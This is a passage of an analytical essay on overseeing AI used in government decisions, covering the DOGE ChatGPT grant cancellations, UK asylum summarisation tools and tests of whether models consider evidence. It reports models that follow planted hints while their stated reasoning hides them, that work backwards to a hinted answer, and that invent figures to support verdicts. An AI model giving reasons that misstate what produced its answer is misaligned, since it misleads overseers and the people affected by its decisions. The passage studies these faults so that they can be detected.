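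The argument from scarce resources is also weaker when the decision-maker is a language model. NHTSA's staff might have argued that they lacked time, but a model can reread a file or consider another option for very little money. The people who check its work still have limited time.

Vermeule extended the argument in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015). A first-order reason is a reason to prefer one option to another, such as evidence that it is safer. Sometimes the evidence provides no such reason, but an agency still has a second-order reason to choose something, perhaps because delay would be worse than either option. It could then rationally toss a coin. Vermeule has called a judge's insistence on first-order reasons in such cases "pathological", as quoted in *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 student note in the *Harvard Law Review*.

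In the same month as State Farm, the Supreme Court upheld an assumption that nobody could know was true. When licensing power plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that permanently stored nuclear waste would not leak. The Court held that judges should be at their most deferential when reviewing predictions "at the frontiers of science".

But someone has to check whether the evidence has run out. In State Farm, White accepted that an agency may act under serious uncertainty, but said it could not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'". NHTSA had to explain the evidence it had and why it was acting before looking for more. Vermeule agrees that courts can ask whether an agency looked hard enough for evidence, though he would have them defer when the value of looking further is unknown.

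An overseer can also test whether a model's supposed toss-ups come out randomly. If they keep going against applicants of one nationality, something other than chance is deciding them. Even fair tosses may be objectionable in individual cases, because a separate toss for each asylum applicant doesn't treat people alike, as a single toss that sets a rule for everybody would.

### What an agency must explain about its AI

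Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn agency actions taken using AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Legal scholars disagree about how closely judges will review these actions.

In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that language models are prone to the faults on White's list. A model may invent facts, lose track of a long record or uncritically accept the prompt's assumptions. Courts already expect agencies to explain the assumptions behind their mathematical models. By the same logic, an agency using a language model would have to explain how it chose, developed and prompted the model, how it validated the outputs and why it considers them reliable. Approving the output without that explanation would be arbitrary. Ascher and Lewis had in mind a proposal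 from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration created to cut spending, to give a human 12 minutes to review an AI-generated plan for deregulation.

Jones and Ünel argue in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that a court probably won't examine how AI contributed to a rule if the final rule weighs the evidence, answers the main objections and gives a coherent explanation, unless something outside the rule makes the court suspicious. Agencies already use computer models and pay contractors to summarise public comments. A rule that does none of this weighing, answering or explaining will fail whether or not AI helped write it.

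In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude argue that judges should apply closer scrutiny when Congress left the agency to make broad value judgments, when the agency used AI to draft or analyse rather than to retrieve documents, and when rights or safety are at stake.

Much of the disagreement is over what an explanation of a model can prove. An agency can describe a model's design, training data and test results even if nobody can say why it reached a particular output. Some scholars think this is enough, since courts have never demanded to see inside an official's mind. *Machine Rulemaking* argues that a carefully designed model can still produce arbitrary results. In its example, the FDA trains a model on reports of side effects. The model predicts that drugs with a certain combination of features will harm children, and the agency makes a rule based on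 that prediction even though nobody can see why the model made it. If the law required the FDA to consider three factors, the agency could give the model data on all three, yet the model might give almost all the weight to two of them, or infer and use a fourth that the law forbids.

A model's average accuracy can hide absurd individual outputs. In Arkansas, an algorithm for assessing disabled patients cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*. The essay argues that an agency cannot know exactly what a model considered, so it cannot know whether its own decision rests on a forbidden factor. Courts cannot know exactly what officials considered either, so they enforce proper procedure instead. The essay points out that courts accept this limit because human decision-makers are unavoidable, whereas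 agencies can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear oaths, and their colleagues can report misconduct.

These objections are strongest against a court that can only read about the model. An overseer with access to the model can run the test for irrelevant factors, which no judge can run on an official. The test can expose a forbidden factor, but it takes further tests to find out whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones.

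### The humanities grants

In April 2025, DOGE staff cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Scholarly associations and authors sued, and Judge McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, described in detail how the staff had chosen which grants to cancel.

The agency's employees had rated its grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox of DOGE took the grants they had marked as unrelated and pasted each short description into ChatGPT. He asked whether it related "at all" to DEI and requested a yes or no with an explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh never read the grant applications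 or the expert reviews.

ChatGPT classified a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes as DEI. Its explanation summarised the project and added "#DEI". It also classified a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps as DEI, on the grounds that the plan promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. When he was later shown some of the explanations, he agreed that they identified no DEI component. He had asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh had refused.

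McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred that the staff wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. This is plausible but still a guess. Running the same descriptions through a neutral prompt that defined DEI would have tested it.

Judge McMahon ruled in May 2026 that DOGE's cancellation of humanities grants violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", as PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports.

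McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. Supreme Court orders in 2025 had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that relying on ChatGPT in this way breaches the APA.

A court applying State Farm would have had ample grounds to question the cancellations. The remark about plastics does not rationally connect the facts to the conclusion, and nobody considered the applications. The associations' complaint, *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026), also alleged that the government had changed long-standing positions without acknowledging it and had ignored how far scholars relied on their grants, which are the concerns in Fox. One version of the cancellation letter cited the president's agenda and the government's fiscal priorities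 without mentioning DEI, so a court would also have had to ask which reasons were the real ones.

An overseer who measured evidence coverage against the prompt alone would have missed the problem with the applications. ChatGPT had only a few sentences about each project, and it could have used all of them without seeing the material that mattered, which was in files nobody gave it. Overseers have to measure coverage against the whole record, including what the people running the model left out.

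McMahon nearly didn't learn about ChatGPT. The government first produced 27 documents as the full record, and none of them mentioned AI, keyword searches or DOGE's part in the decision. In December 2025 she held that she could not apply State Farm to a record that left out how officials had selected the grants, and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. An overseer can avoid depending on such orders by having the system save every prompt, input and output automatically, so the people under review don't choose what goes into the record.

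## Whether the evidence was considered

To measure evidence coverage, an auditor should list the material items in the record before reading the judgment. An auditor who reads a fluent refusal first will tend to list the evidence it discusses and overlook what it leaves out.

For the asylum file, two people who know refugee law read the record separately. Each lists every item that could reasonably affect the outcome and notes which side it favours. An item is usually smaller than a document. The interview, for example, might contain the threats, the weeks with the cousin and the applicant's reason for waiting. The readers open the judgment only after finishing their lists, then mark how it treated each item.

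The two readers won't agree completely on which evidence is material. Suppose one lists 11 items and the other lists 10, with 8 in common, which makes 13 different items. A third reader reviews the five that only one of them listed and removes one, leaving 12. The overseer should also calculate coverage for the eight undisputed items alone, since missing one of those is harder to excuse.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many items both readers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same calculation here gives 11 × 10 ÷ 8, or about 14 items, one more than the readers found between them. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the readers miss items independently, but people with the same training often miss the same ones.

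Items also differ in importance. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reproduces the scale that Britain's Home Office uses to grade errors in asylum work. A minor error would not affect the outcome, a significant one seriously weakens the reasoning, and a critical one means the outcome may not be reliable. Readers can grade each item by how serious an error it would be to omit it. The overseer should then report any critical omission by name, because a judgment that considered eleven trivial items and missed one critical item would still have a high average score.

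With thousands of files, a model may have to draft the lists. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system for hospital records that is trained on clinicians' past summaries. It estimates the probability that a clinician would include each sentence's content, then separately marks whether an AI's summary omits that content, reflects it indirectly or states it directly. A list learned this way reproduces past habits, so if officials have rarely discussed applicants' explanations for delay, a model trained on their decisions will treat such explanations as unimportant.

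An LLM judge can also do the marking, but it needs the list. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations and found them poor at noticing omissions. Rewording the question and taking votes among judges barely helped. The judges did much better when they had to give a verdict on each fact from the transcript in turn, but they still missed an omission if the note restated the fact elsewhere.

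### Mention, engagement and weight

A judgment can name a piece of evidence without using it, so the readers mark three levels. A judgment mentions an item if it names or describes it. It engages with the item if it explains what the item shows or why it is unconvincing. It weighs the item if it explains how much the item counts against the evidence on the other side. Coverage at each level, for each side, is

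items on that side that reach the level ÷ all items on that side

Suppose seven of the 12 items favour the asylum applicant and five count against her. The refusal opens with a paragraph listing the evidence "considered", and it names 11 of the 12 items somewhere. The readers' marks come out as follows:

| | Items | Mentioned | Engaged with | Weighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the applicant | 7 | 6 (86%) | 1 (14%) | 0 (0%) |
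| Against the applicant | 5 | 5 (100%) | 4 (80%) | 3 (60%) |
| Total | 12 | 11 (92%) | 5 (42%) | 3 (25%) |

This refusal responds to only one of the seven items in the applicant's favour, although an overseer who counted mentions would give it 92%. The one item it never mentions is her explanation for the delay, which is that her cousin needed five weeks to raise the money for her journey. That omission is critical because the refusal relies mainly on the delay, and it resembles the fault in State Farm of ignoring an important aspect of the problem.

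An overseer can use unequal coverage to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove unfairness, because the evidence on one side may be weak or repetitive and deserve only a sentence.

The readers also need a rule for what counts as a mention. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), lawyers marked whether a model's answer addressed each issue in a case and, separately, whether it predicted the right conclusion on that issue. Their standard for addressing an issue was loose. If a party argued that a penalty was excessive because the violations were few, minor and unintended, an answer that discussed only whether the penalty was too harsh could still get credit. That standard is reasonable for checking whether a model spotted an issue, but it is too loose for checking whether the model considered the evidence, since an answer could get credit without mentioning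 any of the facts behind the argument.

### AI scientists and their unused results

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for unused evidence in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran three models more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks in eight areas. One task was to identify unknown ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching the results. They then analysed a sample of 626 traces, which are written records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results in order.

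Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under test, labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, and drew links between them. Evidence that an agent collected but never linked to a later step counted as ignored. A hypothesis without a link to a test counted as untested. At least one piece of evidence went unused in 68% of traces, and at least one hypothesis went untested in 53%. Agents revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in only 26%. The models differed considerably:

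| Share of traces with at least one | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested hypothesis | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, so a single unused result in a long run is enough for the trace to count. The labelling rules probably also raised the figure, because they treated every tool response as evidence, however routine, and required the labelling model to omit uncertain links.

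Agents ignored evidence most often (in 82% of traces) in tasks that follow a set workflow, such as running a standard simulation, which were also the tasks they did best. They ignored it least often (60%) in tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses, where they did worse. So, at least between types of task, ignoring more evidence by this measure did not go with more wrong answers. The finding on untested hypotheses is more worrying, because the rate rose to 63% in the tasks where testing matters most.

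Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with the labelling model 95.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.067. The researchers say kappa was low because the experts marked nearly every label correct, which makes chance agreement very high, and they prefer an adjusted statistic, which was 0.853. The experts' agreement that the existing labels are right is weaker evidence about whether the model missed any links, and evidence looks ignored when its link is missing.

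### Removing and adding evidence

A written trace shows what a model wrote about the evidence. A removal test checks whether the verdict depends on it. The overseer deletes one item from a copy of the file, runs the model again and compares the results. Since a model's answers can vary from run to run, each version needs many runs. The effect of an item is then

share of grants with the full file − share of grants without the item

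If the model also gives a confidence score, the overseer can compare the averages, which may move even when the verdict doesn't.

Deleting an item can make the file inconsistent. If the doctor's letter is gone but the applicant still refers to it in her interview, the model may judge her less favorably because the letter is missing. Replacing the item with a neutral version avoids this. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) uses replacement to find omissions in summaries. It swaps one fact in the source for others of the same type, such as one date for another, and leaves the summary unchanged. It then measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary's exact words given each version of the source. Changing a date in the source should make those words noticeably less probable if the summary includes the original date, and should make little difference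 if the summary omits it. Using several replacements keeps one odd choice from deciding the result.

A removal test can mislead when two items support the same point. Suppose the asylum file contains the doctor's letter and a hospital record, both describing the same injuries, and the model grants asylum at these rates:

| Evidence of injury in the file | Share of runs granting asylum |
|---|---|
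| Letter and hospital record | 70% |
| Hospital record only | 68% |
| Letter only | 69% |
| Neither | 35% |

The model relied heavily on the injuries, but either the letter or the hospital record was enough to establish them. The applicant loses two percentage points when only the letter is removed and one when only the hospital record is removed, so each document seems almost unused when tested alone. She loses 35 points when both are removed.

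One remedy is to average each item's effect over every order of removal, which gives its Shapley value. The letter's effect is 2 points if it is removed first and 34 if it is removed second, for an average of 18. The hospital record's effect averages 17, and together they account for all 35 points. The number of combinations to test doubles with each added item, reaching 4,096 for 12 items, so it is usually more practical to group the items by the point they support and remove each group together.

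An item may also have no effect because the model read it and reasonably rejected it. The doctor's letter, for example, might describe injuries that an accident could have caused. The overseer therefore has to compare the test result with the written opinion. If the opinion explains the rejection, the lack of effect is expected. If the opinion calls the letter important but removing it and everything like it changes nothing, something is wrong. An item can also change the verdict without being mentioned in the opinion, which is a problem with the stated reasons.

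An insertion test avoids some of this uncertainty because the overseer knows what ought to happen. The overseer adds a decisive item to copies of the file, one that a competent decision-maker would have to respond to, such as a passport stamp showing that the applicant was abroad on the day of the alleged threats. The overseer puts the stamp on a different page in each copy and counts how often the model responds to it. Other copies should contain equally strong evidence in the applicant's favour, such as a police report naming the men who threatened her, since a model might respond only to reasons for refusal.

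Decisive items are easier to notice than ordinary ones. A model that misses 5% of planted passport stamps probably misses more than 5% of passing remarks in an interview, and even a model that finds every stamp may miss some remarks.

### Evidence lost before the decision

All these tests assume that the decision-maker received the evidence. In British asylum cases, a language model now summarises some of that evidence for the official. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the department's information on conditions in other countries. Open Rights Group reports that both use OpenAI's GPT-4o. The search tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summariser followed in April 2026.

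A legal opinion quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network stresses that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of indexing existing text. If a summary leaves out the applicant's explanation for her delay, an official who relies on it could respond to every sentence in the summary and still miss the explanation.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in which specialists checked every AI summary before officials used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Reviewers found a similar share of decisions satisfactory with and without the tool, and the department concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality.

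That conclusion covers only the summaries that passed the specialists' check, so the pilot did not show what happens when a bad summary reaches an official. The quality scores are also doubtful. Tuckett reports that senior caseworkers regularly check the specialists' work, and in the year from April 2024, which includes the pilot, only 28% of those checks on decisions had a satisfactory result.

Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, after the rollout. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, equal to 15% of the original sample. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* puts the sample at about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases processed in that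 period. Nobody has published the total number of summaries, so the true share could be different.

The 22% can be reliable even though the specialists checked only a small share of the summaries. If they chose them at random, 203 summaries are enough to put the failure rate between about 16% and 28%, however many the tool produced. But officials received nearly all the summaries unchecked.

The failure rate may also exclude many omissions. The specialists score each summary on five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether it left out the most important facts. But Illingworth quotes the department's rule that a summary fails only if it is not useful for orientation or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. A summary could therefore leave out a crucial fact and still pass if the rest was accurate and useful. The 9% in the pilot did include summaries with missing information,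 so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

The department replies that officials don't rely on the summary alone. In *Asylum*, a minister's written reply to Parliament, Norris (2026) said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted in support. Officials who read the full transcript can recover what a summary left out. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved come out of the time spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that reading. This goes a little too far, since a good summary can speed up reading by showing officials what to look for. In the pilot, however, the summaries didn't indicate where in the transcript each point came from, and some officials said the summaries saved little time because of this.

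An insertion test could settle much of this disagreement. The department could take closed cases, remove a decisive fact from the summaries but leave it in the transcripts, and ask officials to decide the cases again as an exercise. If their decisions regularly addressed that fact, the instruction to read everything would be working. When asked, none of the officials in the pilot thought the summaries had influenced them, but people are poor at judging how information they never saw would have affected their decisions.

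Evidence can be lost even earlier, in the interview. Tuckett's inspectors examined 102 asylum cases and found interviewers asking applicants to limit their answers and failing to explore material facts. Many interviewers blamed a two-hour limit on interviews, though the Home Office says that since November 2024 it has allowed up to three hours where necessary.

Losses accumulate across stages. If an interview draws out 90% of the material facts, the summary keeps 90% of those, and the judgment addresses 90% of what is left, the judgment has covered about 73% of the facts. An overseer who compared the judgment only with the summary would report 90%. Applicants are the most likely to notice what is missing, and Illingworth reports that they may correct the record of their interview but are not allowed to see the summary.

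## Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

The reasons in an opinion can support its verdict without having produced it. Suppose an earlier caseworker typed "probably a refusal" at the top of the asylum applicant's file. An overseer runs the model on the file 100 times with that note and 100 times without it. The model refuses the claim 80 times with the note and 30 times without. Every refusal cites the five-week delay and a discrepancy between two dates, which are both in the file and count against her. A lawyer who read any one of these opinions would find that its reasons support a refusal.

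But leaving chance variation aside, the note accounts for at least 50 of the 80 refusals, because only 30 would have happened without it. If ten of the 80 opinions mention the note, at least 40 refusals depended on a note that their opinions leave out.

An opinion can also be faithful but badly reasoned. If a model treats any delay as proof of lying, and writes that it refused a claim for that reason, it has reported the cause correctly even though the reason is a bad one. An overseer therefore has to check separately whether the stated reasons support the verdict and whether they produced it.

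### Checking support

To check support, an auditor judges whether the explanation justifies the verdict. The auditor doesn't have to agree with the verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the auditor. Two smaller models had graded answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria and briefly explained each verdict. The auditor saw the answer, the criterion, the explanation and the verdict.

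If the grader decided that the answer met the criterion, the explanation had to support every required part of the criterion. If the grader decided that it did not, the explanation needed to identify only one part that was missing, contradicted or insufficient. Explanations too vague to justify the verdict failed. When the grader gave a score from 0 to 10, the auditor checked whether the score reasonably summarized what the explanation described, and allowed small differences. An audit of asylum opinions could use similar rules, since granting asylum requires every element of the legal test to be met and refusing it requires only one to fail.

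The researchers compared formats in eight settings, and in seven of them explanations supported yes-or-no verdicts better than they supported scores. Grading all the criteria at once made the smaller grader's explanations support its judgments much less well and had mixed effects on the larger grader.

In seven of the eight settings, explanations written after the verdict supported it better than explanations written before it. A language model writes words in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't have produced it, although earlier reasoning may have produced both. An overseer who chose whichever format supported the verdict better would therefore tend to choose explanations that didn't affect the verdict.

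When the stated reasons support a verdict poorly, something else may have influenced it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes LLM judges marking students' maths solutions. In two of its examples, the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too high a mark, so that error can't fully explain the mark.

Zhang and colleagues give no error rate for their auditor. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested models on the related task of judging whether the rationale for a predicted court outcome was sufficient. On 30 documents from human rights cases, the models reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert and often disagreed with one another. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason to test an auditor before relying on it. An overseer could have lawyers mark a random sample of the same opinions, and could plant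 obvious failures by attaching a refusal to an opinion that argues for a grant. Letting the auditor answer "unclear", as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) did, also helps keep vague explanations from being counted as contradictions.

### Planting a hint

The usual test of cause works like the caseworker's note. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and read its reasoning to see whether it acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is

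switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test of whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer, published by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Turpin's team always put the correct multiple-choice option in the same position in the prompt's examples. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for whatever answer the models had chosen.

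In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested whether reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced the computation inside a model that had been given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but the trace showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards to find a step that would lead to 4.

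Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint. They switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, excluding cases where the hint only reordered the options. Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a search for telltale phrases counted any match as an acknowledgment, and a panel of three models judged the remaining cases.

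| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
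| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The large gap for the professor hint shows how much the results depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. A model can note that a professor favours an answer, appear to work the problem out independently and then choose the professor's answer. When Claude Sonnet 4 classified the responses, acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its 2025 result, but this may not be an improvement, because Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria were broader and the model may have changed.

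Acknowledgments were also much more common in the reasoning traces than in the final answers. A rough keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An overseer who stores only the final opinion would lose most of this evidence, and an applicant who receives only the opinion would not see it either.

### Hints in harder cases

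These questions had correct answers, and the hints were easy to spot. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions that depend on values or attitudes, including one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The hint was a sign of the user's leanings, placed either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. It was either a plain summary or raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer the preference.

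All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the hint came through a tool rather than a user message, and also when they had to infer the hint. An asylum model would meet both conditions if it retrieved a file containing old emails between officials. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed the gap mainly because they became more likely to follow hints in user messages without saying so.

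The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect answers that followed the user's preference. Given one transcript with such an answer and one without, it would rank them correctly 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by at most two percentage points, and made no detectable difference when the hint came through a tool.

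Models that act as judges have done worse. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts that carried invented labels about their authors or dates. For factual explanations, swapping the labels shifted the judges' choices by about 18 percentage points on average, and 10% of their justifications mentioned the labels. For creative writing, which has no correct answer to check, the shift was 23 points and only 2% of justifications mentioned them. The mention rates cover all justifications, not just those for verdicts that changed, so they aren't comparable with Young's. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku.

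Mentioning a factor doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict, either. One judge, Qwen3-235B, mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its justifications for the factual texts, although swapping the ethnicity labels barely affected its choices.

### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers infer too much when an explanation doesn't mention the hint. Any short explanation leaves out part of a complicated process, so it may omit the hint and still describe real steps. They applied other tests to explanations that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the written reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one, so the reasoning had often affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

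They also generated many explanations for each question, and one small model had an almost 90% chance of acknowledging a professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the omissions came from compression. However, if each attempt had only a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 independent attempts would produce at least one acknowledgment about 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89. So the result is compatible with a model that usually leaves the hint out. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of acknowledgment for hints in metadata or visual marks.

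Their distinction matters less to an overseer than to a researcher studying how models work. If the caseworker's note changed the asylum verdict, an opinion that omits it misleads the reader even if everything it says is accurate. But the finding about repeated attempts is useful in an audit, because reading 16 explanations for one file may reveal an influence that a single opinion leaves out.

### The Stability Trap

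Repeated runs can also show how loosely a model's reasons and verdicts are connected. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models check 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements, all about invented employees. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text stayed within its word limit or had a constructive tone, and justified each answer. Each model judged every text 90 times, at the setting that makes its output least random.

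The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala extracted the central number, quotation or claim from each and grouped those that were nearly identical. He then calculated the largest group's share of the runs. This share was 99% for a question about whether a review contained a particular phrase, 35% to 83% for questions about tone and style, and 19% for a question about a 200-word limit.

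If a model counts 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, at least one count is wrong, yet the verdict both times is that the text is short enough. The exact count therefore didn't decide the verdict. Shergadwala concludes that the models invented evidence to support a verdict of compliance. But a model could also have a fairly good sense that a text is under 200 words and invent only the exact figure. The study's results fit either explanation because it measured stability and not accuracy, which a simple program could have checked by counting the words.

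Variation in the other justifications is less worrying. A model might quote "transform" on one run and "lead" on another to show that a career statement is action-oriented. Both may be good examples, but the strict grouping treats them as different reasons. Stable reasons aren't necessarily the ones that produced the verdict, since a model can repeat the same false explanation every time.

Suppose the asylum model refuses the claim in all 20 runs, citing the delay in eight, the dates in seven and missing documents in five. The applicant receives one of these opinions and can't tell what she would have to answer to change the result. The overseer could add convincing answers to the file, first one at a time and then all together, as with the doctor's letter and the hospital record. If the model still refuses with all three problems resolved, something else is causing the refusals.

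### When a good justification is enough

People don't always know why they decide as they do either. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Except in rare cases like the census one, courts don't ask whether an official's stated reasons were the real ones. In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping wants a stricter standard for an agency's AI, requiring its explanations to match the reasoning the model actually followed.

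A sound justification can also be valuable regardless of what caused the decision. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Similarly, if the asylum file proves that the applicant is also a citizen of a safe country that would protect her, a refusal on that ground is correct even if the caseworker's note prompted it. An official can verify the citizenship and adopt the reason as their own.

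Credibility findings seldom rest on reasons that strong. An overseer can test how strong a justification is by asking the model to write the best opinion for the other side, then showing both to lawyers who don't know which verdict the model reached. If the lawyers find the two equally convincing, the justification is weak evidence that the verdict was right, and what produced the verdict matters more.

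An overseer who wants to predict the model's next verdict needs to know what caused the earlier ones. Someone who believed the opinions in the opening example would expect applicants with consistent dates and no delay to succeed. But those applicants might still lose if a caseworker had left a discouraging note, and rewriting the model's instructions about delay might change nothing. To test whether the opinions help with prediction, the overseer can ask two groups to forecast the model's verdicts on new files and show only one group the model's past opinions. If that group's forecasts are no more accurate, the opinions are little help in understanding how the model decides.

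The overseer can also require the model to write its reasons before its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had LLM judges write notes on each criterion, with quoted passages, before scoring two summaries. The judges could not edit the notes afterwards and had to base their scores on them alone. This made both their verdicts and their explanations less sensitive to misleading labels. A stricter version would give the notes to a fresh run of the model that never sees the file, so its verdict could depend only on the notes. The caseworker's remark could still influence which evidence went into the notes, so the overseer would also have to check how well the notes cover the record.

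## Whether one judgment is coherent

A model can give several answers about one case that each look reasonable but can't all be right. To find such conflicts, an overseer asks the model different questions about the same case file, each in a fresh conversation so that the model can't adjust later answers to fit earlier ones.

Suppose the overseer asks the asylum model about two claims. Claim A is that militiamen threatened the applicant, and claim B is that they would harm her if she went back. These invented answers break three rules of probability:

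| What the overseer compares | Rule | Model's answers | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | The chances of A and of not-A add up to 100% | 60% and 60% | 20 points |
| A whole and its parts | "A and B" is no likelier than A, and no likelier than B | 45% for both together, 60% for A, 40% for B | 5 points |
| A conditional and its components | The chance of A, times the chance of B if A is true, equals the chance of "A and B" | 60% × 50% = 30%, against 45% | 15 points |

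The overseer can test ratings in a similar way. The five-week delay in the file has at least three possible explanations: the applicant was raising money, she underestimated the danger, or nobody had threatened her. The model rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 5, then compares them two at a time. The explanation with the higher rating should win each comparison, and the comparisons shouldn't form a cycle, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The overseer can then measure the share of pairs where ratings and comparisons conflict, and the share of triples that form a cycle.

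The wording of the questions matters because statements that seem opposite may both be false. "Her account is accurate" and "she is lying" are both false if she is honestly mistaken, so a model can give them probabilities of 50% and 30% without contradicting itself. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers helps to separate real contradictions, like many of those in GPT-4's forecasts, from run-to-run variation.

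One bad answer can cause several violations, so counting violations can exaggerate the problem. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures how far a set of probabilities is from the nearest coherent set. For example, if distance is the sum of squared differences and a model gives 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, at a distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

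### Less accurate whatever the facts are

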